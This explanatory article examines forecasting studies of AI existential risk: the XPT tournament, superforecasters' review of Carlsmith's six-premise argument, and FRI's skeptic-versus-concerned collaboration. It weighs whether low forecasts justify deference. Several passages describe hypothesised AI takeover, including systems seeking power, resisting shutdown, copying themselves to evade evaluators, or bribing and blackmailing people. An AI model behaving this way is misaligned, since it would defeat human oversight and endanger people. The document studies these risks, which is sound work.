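# Should low forecasts from superforecasters lower your own estimate of AI risk?

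## What did the 2022 forecasting tournament find about AI risk?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting contest that ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants estimated how likely AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers were to kill a large part of humanity, or nearly all of it, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They then spent months trying to improve one another's estimates through debate. About half were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, and the rest were specialists in the dangers themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, ran the tournament and published the results in July 2023 in *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023). The two groups disagreed widely and hardly converged. They were furthest apart on AI. The median superforecaster put the chance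 of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI specialist put it at 3%.

Anyone who already thought the danger was high now had to account for the fact that people with proven forecasting skill had studied the same question for months and reached much lower estimates. Whether this should lower anyone's own estimate depends partly on who these forecasters were and how they arrived at their numbers.

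### What a superforecaster is

The title "superforecaster" goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose Good Judgment Project took part in forecasting tournaments funded by the US government. Entrants put probabilities on questions such as who would win a foreign election, what gold would cost, or whether protests would break out in a certain country. Once the outcomes were known, the researchers scored everyone and gave the title to the most accurate.

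A person who said 70% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens, so researchers score forecasts with a "proper scoring rule", a formula under which forecasters do best on average by reporting exactly what they believe. A common one is the squared error. If the forecast is *p*, the penalty is (1 − *p*)² when the event happens and *p*² when it does not. Someone who believes the chance is *q* expects a penalty of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Shading the number up to sound bold, or down to sound sober, therefore raises the expected penalty. Over enough questions, luck plays a small part in a forecaster's total score.

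In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), FRI's research director says that superforecasters stay accurate over time on short-run questions of this kind. But that record covers questions resolved within about two years, while the XPT included forecasts for dates as far as 78 years away. Hadshar, in a summary written jointly with FRI, adds that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' skill carries over to technical fields like AI, to long-range questions, or to events unlike those of the past.

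### How the tournament worked

Karger and Tetlock applied for funding for the tournament in the summer of 2021. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six, with one in ten for AI alone. Ord's term includes any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, not only extinction. Many people cited his estimates, but they were one man's judgement. Karger and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of many experts across all the dangers and could not find one. Their team spent about six months on definitions alone, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered outcomes ranging from nuisance to extinction.

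Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. The organisers recruited experts by writing to people in universities, companies and think tanks and asking them to pass the invitation on. About 500 applied. Analysts used the applicants' publications and work history to select 32 experts on AI, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk, 9 on climate, and 15 generalists who study long-run risks to humanity. Karger acknowledges that this was a convenience sample of experts willing to give four months to the project. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Selection may also have worked in the opposite direction. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks, and some of the most worried experts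 may have been too busy working on the dangers to spend months forecasting them.

Participants first forecast alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams, with experts from all the fields mixed together, and asked them to discuss and revise their forecasts. In the third stage, they merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to engage with each other's arguments in writing on an online platform. In the fourth, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants had to explain their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words. They all answered the core questions about extinction and catastrophe, and each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, some of them on AI progress, whose outcomes a later section covers.

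The tournament paid forecasters for both persuasion and accuracy. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. For questions that would resolve early, the organisers set aside funds to pay accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule.

Such a bonus doesn't work for questions about 2100, because few people will try harder today for ten dollars at the end of the century, and nobody could collect a bonus for correctly predicting extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had argued that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback comes slowly and good early signs of the long-run outcome are hard to find. The organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring". On each long-range question, participants gave their own belief and predicted what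 the superforecasters and the experts would each say. The closer those two predictions were to the groups' actual answers, the higher the participant's score.

The reasoning is that if you expect careful people to get close to the truth but can't see their answers, your best guess at their answer will be close to your best guess at the truth. This only works with a group you expect to be accurate. If asked to predict a random passer-by's view on a hard question, a sensible person might say 50% regardless of their own view.

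In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had tested the method on questions with checkable answers. As Karger describes the experiment, 1,500 members of the public forecast the same short-run events in three groups of 500. One group just gave their opinions, one was paid for being close to what happened, and one was paid for being close to what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid group. This is decent evidence that the method works for short-run questions, but it isn't direct evidence that it works for questions about 2100.

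The published figures for 2050 and 2100 are mainly what participants themselves believed. Of the three numbers they gave, this was the only one that carried no payment, though the reward for predicting others' answers well may have made them think harder about the subject.

### The estimates

In the XPT, "extinction" meant that AI would wipe out humanity or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, and "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. FRI aggregated each group's forecasts by taking the median, the middle answer when they are ranked from lowest to highest. This choice makes a large difference here. One superforecaster began with a 21.9% chance of AI extinction by 2030, while the group's median was one in a million. In a group of 88, that single answer would raise the mean to about 0.25%, some 2,500 times the median.

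These are the medians that Hadshar gives for the 88 superforecasters and the 29 or 30 AI experts who answered:

| Danger from AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

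The size of the gap between experts and superforecasters depends on the measure. For extinction by 2030, the experts' figure is 200 times the superforecasters', though both are tiny. For extinction by 2100, the ratio is only about eight, but the difference is more than 2.5 percentage points, up from almost zero. Karger declines to say which measure is right. The ratio matters to someone who multiplies a probability by the size of the loss, while someone who wants to keep the risk below a fixed limit, say 5%, will care about the probability itself.

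The superforecasters also considered AI the largest single source of extinction risk. They put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 at 0.074%, a fifth of their figure for AI. They thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, at 4% compared with 2.13%. For all causes combined, the median expert from all fields gave a 6% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 1% and 9%.

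Specialists and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%, so the specialists did not simply give high numbers to everything. The geological record supplies something like a base rate for those risks, and the two groups disagreed about risks that have no such record.

The superforecasters also expected AI to keep advancing, though more slowly than the experts did. Their median date for an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. The superforecasters expected an AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2050, and the experts expected this by 2038. The two groups disagreed more about how such systems would affect the world. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the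 superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an economic change as profound, had arrived by 2070, and then to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median therefore fell from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. This suggests that the two groups disagreed partly about whether such AI would arrive in time, but most of the disagreement remained when both assumed it would.

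Hadshar collected both sides' arguments from the teams' written summaries. Participants with low estimates thought that current methods might need a further breakthrough, and that AI enthusiasts had a poor forecasting record. They expected governments to regulate AI and companies to keep it away from critical systems. Above all, they emphasized how hard it would be to kill nearly everyone. One team doubted that an AI would bother to hunt down remote populations, noting that the Sahara has two million inhabitants and that uncontacted peoples alone number about ten thousand, twice the question's threshold for extinction.

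Participants with high estimates answered that an AI might have reason to stop people from switching it off, or might, without any hostility, use up what humans need to live. They also thought that people would hand over control to AI because it was efficient, that a very capable system could invent weapons nobody had thought of, and that one careless developer would be enough to cause a disaster.

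The argument about remote survivors probably explains less of the gap than its prominence suggests. The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by 2100 is about 18% of their median for catastrophe, and the experts' is 25%. Dividing one median by another is a rough method, but the two groups seem to differ much more on whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity than on whether it would then kill the rest.

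The superforecasters still cared about AI risk despite their low forecasts. When FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share.

### Few changed their minds

The organisers had hoped for more agreement than they got. In the private first round, superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.5%, and AI experts put it at 6%. By the end, the figures were 0.38% and 3%. The difference had fallen from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

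Karger does not want to put much weight on even this movement. It is statistically significant in a test that treats the forecasts as independent, but forecasts from people who argued on the same teams for months are hardly independent. News during those months, such as growing attention to AI safety, may have reassured the experts, rather than anything the superforecasters said. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts as a group might have moved further if the dropouts had stayed, although Karger's impression is that those who left would not have moved much.

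*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, concludes that neither side materially moved the other. That would be strange if participants had been ideal reasoners who revised their probabilities by the rules of probability theory with each new argument. According to the paper, it is less strange if they were ordinary people looking to confirm what they already believed, on questions so far in the future that they would never be embarrassed by a wrong forecast.

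People who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates of biological and nuclear risk. This may be partly because some people are more pessimistic by temperament. But the risks may also be linked, and anyone who expects AI to make it easier to build a pathogen or start a war should raise all three estimates. Karger thinks the tournament's data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

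### Those who read the others best

Reciprocal scoring measured how well participants predicted each other's answers, which is called "intersubjective accuracy". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that, among both superforecasters and experts, the participants who did best on this measure gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the 16 superforecasters in the top fifth had a median of 0.088%, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. The five AI experts in the top fifth of their group had a median of 0.24%, against 3% for all AI experts, which is also lower than the median for all superforecasters.

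In the journal version, Karger and colleagues also report that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. These participants made extreme forecasts only for the long range.

The superforecasters' better scores at predicting other forecasters are a reason to lean towards their low numbers, if that skill goes with skill at predicting events. Hadshar notes that some evidence connects reciprocal scores with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether the connection holds over decades. Familiarity may also explain the better scores. The superforecasters were no better than the experts at predicting experts, and their whole advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together, so they could know each other's opinions very well without knowing anything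 special about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later found no correlation between short-run accuracy about events and beliefs about existential risk.

### Inside view, outside view and deference

An inside view is an estimate from your own reasoning about the case. For example, a couple planning a new kitchen might list the jobs, add up the days and get three weeks. An outside view starts from base rates or other people's judgements. The couple would be taking an outside view if they started from their neighbours' kitchens, which took about eight weeks each.

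Now a friend who has fitted many kitchens hears about the plan and says "seven weeks". If the friend explains that the worktop alone takes five weeks to arrive, and the couple revise their estimate for that reason, the friend has persuaded them. If the friend gives no reason, or one they find unconvincing, and they still move to six weeks because the friend is usually right about these things, they are deferring. Deference is changing one's probability because of what others believe, without being persuaded by their reasons.

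Karger remembers experts in the XPT who wrote that they had based their forecast on Ord's book, and a superforecaster who replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and no evidence at all. Those experts were deferring to Ord. A reader who lowers their own estimate because of the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast, without finding any of their arguments convincing, is also deferring, in this case to a group with a good record on two-year questions.

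## Did longer debate bring forecasters and worried experts together?

A low forecast deserves less weight if the forecaster never understood the case for a higher one, and several readers of the XPT results suspected this had happened. The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that even a smart person could absorb the subject in a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part in the tournament, noticed nobody there with substantial expertise in machine learning.

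Two studies that finished in May 2023 had forecasters examine AI risk in more depth. In one, superforecasters went through a single long argument for AI risk, premise by premise. In the other, eleven people with low estimates, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks discussing the risk with eleven people who had high estimates. The forecasters in both studies still gave low estimates at the end, but their answers show much more precisely which parts of the argument they reject.

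### Six premises

Joe Carlsmith, then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on whether power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The worry is that an AI system with its own goal might gather money, computers or influence, and resist being switched off, because these things help with almost any goal. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, recommended a $231,000 contract for superforecasters to review the report and make their own forecasts. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's forecasting project, ran the review.

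Carlsmith had split his argument into six premises. The probability of each one assumes that all the earlier ones have come true, so multiplying them gives the probability of the whole chain. The running products in this table show how each side's estimate shrinks along the way:

| Premise (by 2070) | Superforecasters | Carlsmith | Running product, superforecasters | Running product, Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
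| 1. It is possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their own situation | 80% | 65% | 80% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 90% | 80% | 72% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power against their makers' wishes are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 58% | 40% | 42% | 21% |
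| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion in damage | 25% | 65% | 10% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 5% | 40% | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 40% | 95% | 0.2% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's answers multiply to about 5%, roughly 25 times the superforecasters' 0.2%. But the superforecasters were more pessimistic than he was on each of the first three premises. They thought it more likely that the technology would arrive, that people would want to build it, and that a safe version would be much harder to make than an unsafe one. The product of their answers on those three premises is twice his.

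The whole gap comes from the last three premises. The superforecasters' answers to these multiply to 0.5%, and Carlsmith's to about 25%. The fifth premise makes the most difference, because his 40% is eight times their 5%. So the superforecasters thought dangerous systems would probably be tempting to deploy, and gave a one-in-four chance that such systems would do enormous damage, but they expected the damage to stop well short of a permanent loss of human control.

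The sixth premise is partly a matter of values, and a good record of predicting elections and gold prices doesn't give anyone special authority on it. But without that premise, the superforecasters' estimate would be 0.5% and Carlsmith's 5.4%, still about a factor of ten apart.

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters directly for the probability of the whole catastrophe. Their median answer was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the six steps. Part of the difference is arithmetical, because each median is calculated separately and the six together may not match anyone's view. Suppose three forecasters consider a chain of two steps. The first gives 5% and 100%, the second gives 100% and 5%, and the third gives 10% and 10%. Their products are 5%, 5% and 1%, so the median product is 5%. But the median for each step is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives only 1%.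 When forecasters doubt different steps, multiplying the medians counts all their doubts together.

People also don't multiply in their heads. One reviewer gave six answers that multiply to 0.4%, but put the overall chance at 15%. Some critics of this method call the underlying problem the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone considering the fifth premise may not fully imagine a world in which the first four have come true, and so may answer too low. Each further premise compounds the error. If that happened here, the direct answer is the better guide. But the product can also be higher than the direct answer. When 21 reviewers first answered on their own in September 2022, their medians multiplied to 0.9%, three times their median direct answer of 0.3%. The 1% is the fairer figure to compare with Carlsmith's 5%, because it is the answer to the question people care about.

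The superforecasters also disagreed among themselves. Good Judgment classed ten of the 21 as AI experts. Three of those ten put the overall chance at 5% or more, and three put it below one in a million. Two of the other eleven gave 5% or more.

The median direct answer rose from 0.3% to 1% between September 2022 and May 2023. During that time the reviewers challenged one another on a shared platform, other superforecasters joined them, and OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from argument.

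The review also included a question with a later deadline. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. If it did, they gave a 6% chance that humanity would go extinct, or lose most of its potential, by 2200 because it had lost control of such AI. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than twice the 1% they gave for Carlsmith's chain by 2070. The two questions differ in wording as well as date, but some of the superforecasters' apparent optimism may come from expecting the danger later.

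### Eight weeks of discussion

Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the reviewers' views after reading their reviews, but written reviews give neither side much chance to answer the other. FRI's adversarial collaboration, which ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023, had the two sides talk directly. In this kind of study, people who disagree try to state each other's views fairly and to agree on what evidence would change their minds. FRI published the results in March 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues.

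All eleven members of the skeptic group had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT, and had impressed FRI or other participants with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two domain experts. For the concerned group, FRI looked for people likely to give more than 10%. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which was also funding the study, and then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for general researchers who knew the subject. Several of these had strong public forecasting records.

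FRI paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Most of the discussion took place on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one call with someone from the other side. They had to summarise each other's views and look for questions that might settle their disagreement. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The skeptics also read *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays on advanced AI by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

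Most of this extra material presented the case for concern to skeptics, so the project is a fairly good test of whether their forecasts were low because they hadn't heard the arguments. It is a weaker test of the complaint that worried experts spend too little time with thoughtful skeptics.

The participants forecast an "existential catastrophe" caused by AI by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy worth less than $1 trillion a year. Their estimates at the beginning and the end were:

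| Group | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end | Range, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The two groups' median estimates moved slightly closer, almost entirely because the concerned group's fell. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them, though three of the six credited new attention to AI from governments and the public, not the skeptics' arguments. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered theirs, not counting one who corrected a typing error. Their median rose slightly, while their mean fell. At the end, the most worried skeptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group.

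FRI chose these people because they disagreed, so neither median measures what superforecasters or AI researchers in general believe. The selection also made convergence less likely, since anyone who had raised their forecast above 1% because of the XPT could not have joined the skeptics.

Small changes in belief are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated. Some of those scholars could learn from new studies they had run, whereas FRI's participants could exchange arguments about 2100 but not test them with an experiment.

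### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for why the gap persisted. The two sides might not have engaged enough to understand each other. They might have expected different things to happen by 2030, or agreed about 2030 but expected different things later. Or they might have differed on something more basic than AI, such as what counts as good evidence.

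FRI tested the first explanation by asking everyone at the end to name the three best arguments on each side. The two groups gave similar lists. Concerned participants could explain the skeptics' arguments that extinction seems to require many unprecedented failures, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. Skeptics could explain the concerned group's arguments that AI was improving quickly, that nobody knew how to make very capable systems share human aims, and that competition might tempt developers to be careless.

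FRI calls this moderate evidence against a failure of understanding, which seems about right. A person can list an argument without seeing why others find it persuasive, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptics as a group, as was one skeptic with the concerned group. Still, after a median of 80 hours, it is hard to argue that the skeptics simply didn't know what the concerned participants were worried about.

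A dispute over the word "extinction" doesn't explain the gap either. FRI also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The skeptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%. The ratio between the groups was much smaller than for existential catastrophe, but they were still 31 percentage points apart. The Good Judgment review also supports this conclusion, since Carlsmith's catastrophe does not require anyone to die and the superforecasters still gave it only a 1% chance.

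### Looking for a question that would settle it

Most of the project's effort went into testing the second explanation, that the sides disagreed about 2100 because they expected different things by 2030. If that were right, events would settle much of the argument within a few years. Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearer-term questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the long-run risk. FRI selected 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes each and four for forecasts of about an hour. For each crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and what their estimate of the long-run risk would be if it happened. FRI used these answers to calculate what their estimate should be if it did not.

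A good crux has to be reasonably uncertain as well as important. If an event would change everyone's mind but almost certainly won't happen, people learn little from waiting to see whether it does. FRI therefore measured "value of information", the amount by which someone expects the answer to a crux to change their estimate.

FRI's example is a forecaster called Alice, who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, she will raise her risk estimate to 28%. If it does not, she has to lower it to about 15.7%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, must average out to what she believes now:

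0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%

She has a 35% chance of moving up by 8 points and a 65% chance of moving down by 4.3 points, so the average size of the move is about 5.6 points.

FRI didn't use percentage points for its main measure, because it thinks a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. It used a logarithmic scale. If someone's estimate moves from *p* to *q*, the size of the change is

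*D* = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

This is the extra penalty, under a logarithmic scoring rule, that Alice would expect if she kept reporting *p* after learning enough to believe *q*. With logarithms to base 10, *D* is about 0.0080 if the AI shows these abilities and 0.0027 if it does not. Weighting these by 35% and 65% gives a value of information of 0.0045. The most informative question possible would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen, which is worth 0.217 to someone who puts its probability at 20%. Alice's question is worth about 2% of that. Even so, it would have ranked among the better cruxes for the concerned group.

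The table below gives the median answers for some of the cruxes. For comparison, the concerned group's median risk estimate at the start was 25%, and the skeptics' was 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: AI risk if it happens | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: AI risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
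| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to AI alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |

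Both groups gave a 5% chance of a theoretical solution to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend. Such a solution would almost end the concerned group's worry but would not change the median skeptic's view. Faster economic growth, a popular topic in public arguments about AI, would not change the view of the median member of either group.

The crux about AI evading shutdown was the best candidate for bringing the sides together. FRI looked at all 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, and used a pair in the middle, given the aliases Blake and Yael, as an example. Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators found these abilities by 2030, Blake's estimate would rise to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they did not, Blake's estimate would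 barely change and Yael's would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19 points.

Blake thought the discovery had a 15% chance and Yael thought 31.5%. FRI combined these into about 22%. On a simple weighted average, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On FRI's measure, which uses the logarithmic scale, the gap shrinks by 5.35%, or 1.2 points. So one of the best questions that 22 people could find in two months would be expected to remove about a twentieth of the disagreement. Most of that reduction would come from the concerned side becoming slightly less worried if nothing alarming happened.

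In principle, a single question could explain almost all of a disagreement about AI risk. Suppose one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it did not. They disagree about how likely that growth is, so in 2030 they would agree almost completely. FRI looked for a question like this and didn't find one.

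The low figure could have several causes. One is that the years to 2030 are a small part of the time until 2100. FRI may also have missed better questions, and it never asked what people would think if several surprising things happened together. A skeptic's low starting point also limits how much they can expect to move. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because that possibility alone would put their current estimate above 0.1%.

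These forecasts are also rather unstable. One question asked whether AI would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said such deaths would raise their estimate of the risk to 37%. When FRI asked again and recommended spending an hour, the median was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Participants can also be wrong about how they will react. Concerned forecasters often expected new AI policies to barely affect their forecasts, but several changed them after policy news during the project. The 5% figure shows what participants expected to happen to their disagreement, but the actual change may differ. A later section covers which cruxes have since come true.

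### Why they still disagreed

Both groups thought powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would by then outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work, and the concerned group's median was 88%. Doubts about whether such AI would arrive in time seemed to explain some of the gap in the XPT, but they cannot explain much of this one.

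The skeptics doubted that AI would become dominant soon afterwards. They thought the last few per cent of tasks could take a long time, as they have with self-driving cars, and that an AI would need far better robots than today's before it could control much in the physical world. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, perhaps because of its cost or a collective decision. The concerned group put that chance at 4%. Its members replied that an AI as capable as a person would speed up the research needed to build a better one, and that it could act in the world through computer systems or by paying, bribing or blackmailing people. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

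The two groups also disagreed about what an AI would want. Much of the concerned group's case rests on "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different final goals will tend to want the same intermediate things, such as resources and freedom from interference. Humans could then be in the way even if the AI had no ill will towards them. The skeptics accepted that this was possible, but they thought that few of the vast range of goals an AI could have would require wiping out humanity, and they wanted evidence from real systems before treating the dangerous goals as likely. Several added that a clever system might well avoid deception and violence because both use up resources and are risky. Concerned participants answered that a system trained on a safe goal could still learn a dangerous one that only became apparent in new conditions.

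FRI's fourth explanation is that the groups reason differently about anything unprecedented. Skeptics tended to treat extinction as the end of a long chain of events, in which AI has to become very capable, acquire a harmful goal, escape control and then succeed in killing almost everyone, all before 2100. Multiplying the chances of each step gives a small probability of extinction. Concerned participants often treated survival as the outcome that requires many steps. People have to solve alignment, every leading developer has to use the solution, and governments have to keep control of the rest, so survival looks unlikely once those chances are multiplied. One concerned participant called the two habits "default-success" and "default-failure".

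Carlsmith's six premises have the first form, since every extra premise can only lower the final number. His own figures show that this form doesn't force a tiny answer, but it does determine which side has to prove its case at every step. Neither form is more logical, because if both groups gave accurate conditional probabilities, they would get the same answer with either chain. The choice matters because people who are unsure of those probabilities tend to give middling ones, and multiplying several middling probabilities produces a small number.

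The two sides also looked to different precedents. Skeptics pointed out that societies usually change slowly and that earlier alarms about technology, such as the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000, were followed by little harm. Blake said, "Whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory." Concerned participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Nobody in the project had a neutral way to decide which kind of precedent AI resembles more.

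In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that the skeptics spent longer on each question and met more of their deadlines, which might be a sign of greater conscientiousness. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experience. This is only weak evidence that the groups differed in temperament, since each had eleven people and no one took a personality test.

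### Whose change of mind would count

For each group, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster's estimate would reach 5%, and the concerned group's was whether alignment researchers would halve their estimates.

Each group gave the other side's authorities much less weight than its own. On FRI's measure, a change of mind among alignment researchers was worth 2.43% of a perfect answer to the median concerned participant and nothing to the median skeptic. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not have changed their estimates. A change of mind among superforecasters was worth 1.15% to the median skeptic and 0.43% to the median concerned participant. So the concerned group expected to learn much more from superforecasters changing their minds than the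 skeptics did from alignment researchers changing theirs.

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this was simple loyalty. They think participants probably reasoned that if people they trust had changed their minds by 2030, something must have happened to justify it. A skeptic whom FRI calls Gus gave a similar reason for ignoring the alignment researchers. Their arguments hadn't convinced him so far, so he saw no reason to follow them if they later changed their minds, unless he knew why.

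## Who lowered their own estimate because of these results?

Gus would not defer to alignment researchers whose reasons he didn't accept. In 2023, people outside the project who were worried about AI learned that superforecasters they respected were much less worried, and had to decide whether to defer to them. A few lowered their estimates, but not many cases have been published, and most of the published changes were small or made for reasons other than deference.

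### Carlsmith's small shift

Carlsmith published an estimate of 5% in April 2021 but had raised it to more than 10% by May 2022. The 1% that Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a year later was a fifth of his original estimate but less than a tenth of his most recent one.

Later in 2023 he wrote that he had not moved heavily in their direction, "though I have updated somewhat". He gave no new number, so the change could have been half a percentage point or several.

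This looks like deference, because the reviewers' written arguments had not moved him much. Superforecasters generally arrived at lower numbers than his, even after studying the arguments in some depth, and he treated that as evidence in itself. Financial markets and academic economists also seemed less inclined than he was to expect explosive AI-driven growth, and all of this together made him somewhat more skeptical of his inside view. One XPT participant replied that most superforecasters in that tournament had not studied the arguments in any depth. That is a fair objection to relying on the XPT, but the Good Judgment reviewers had gone through Carlsmith's own argument premise by premise.

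Carlsmith also had a reason from probability theory. If higher forecasts would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him less worried, because nobody can consistently expect new evidence to push them in only one direction. How far he had to move depends on how surprising the low forecasts were. Suppose someone who puts the risk at 12% would have gone up to 20% if the superforecasters had turned out to be just as worried. If that person thought this as likely as not, low forecasts must take them down to 4%, since 20% and 4% average 12%. But if they were already 80% sure that the forecasts would be low, they only need to go down to 10%:

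0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 10% = 12%

Carlsmith had not written down a prediction, but he thought he would have expected the lower result. He had also taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. By this reasoning, a small shift was about right.

He did see one argument for moving further. Two people can know the same considerations and weigh them differently, and he suspected that good forecasters have their biggest advantage in this weighing. Written reviews show little of it, so if he is right, finding the reviews unconvincing is not a very good reason to ignore the forecasters' numbers.

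### A blogger who put a weight on the forecasters

The most explicit case is Liam Robins, a blogger in Washington. He has published his calculations twice, first in June 2025 in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025). "P(doom)" is a common nickname for the probability that AI destroys humanity or ruins its future. Robins gave a probability to each of several claims that would make doom unlikely, such as that AI developers will manage to stop a dangerous system. Combining these probabilities gave a 30.63% chance of doom by 2040.

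He then discounted this figure three times. He multiplied it by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.6 because AI developers and governments did not seem alarmed, and by 0.2 because superforecasters thought the risk was low:

30.63% × 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.2 ≈ 2.76%

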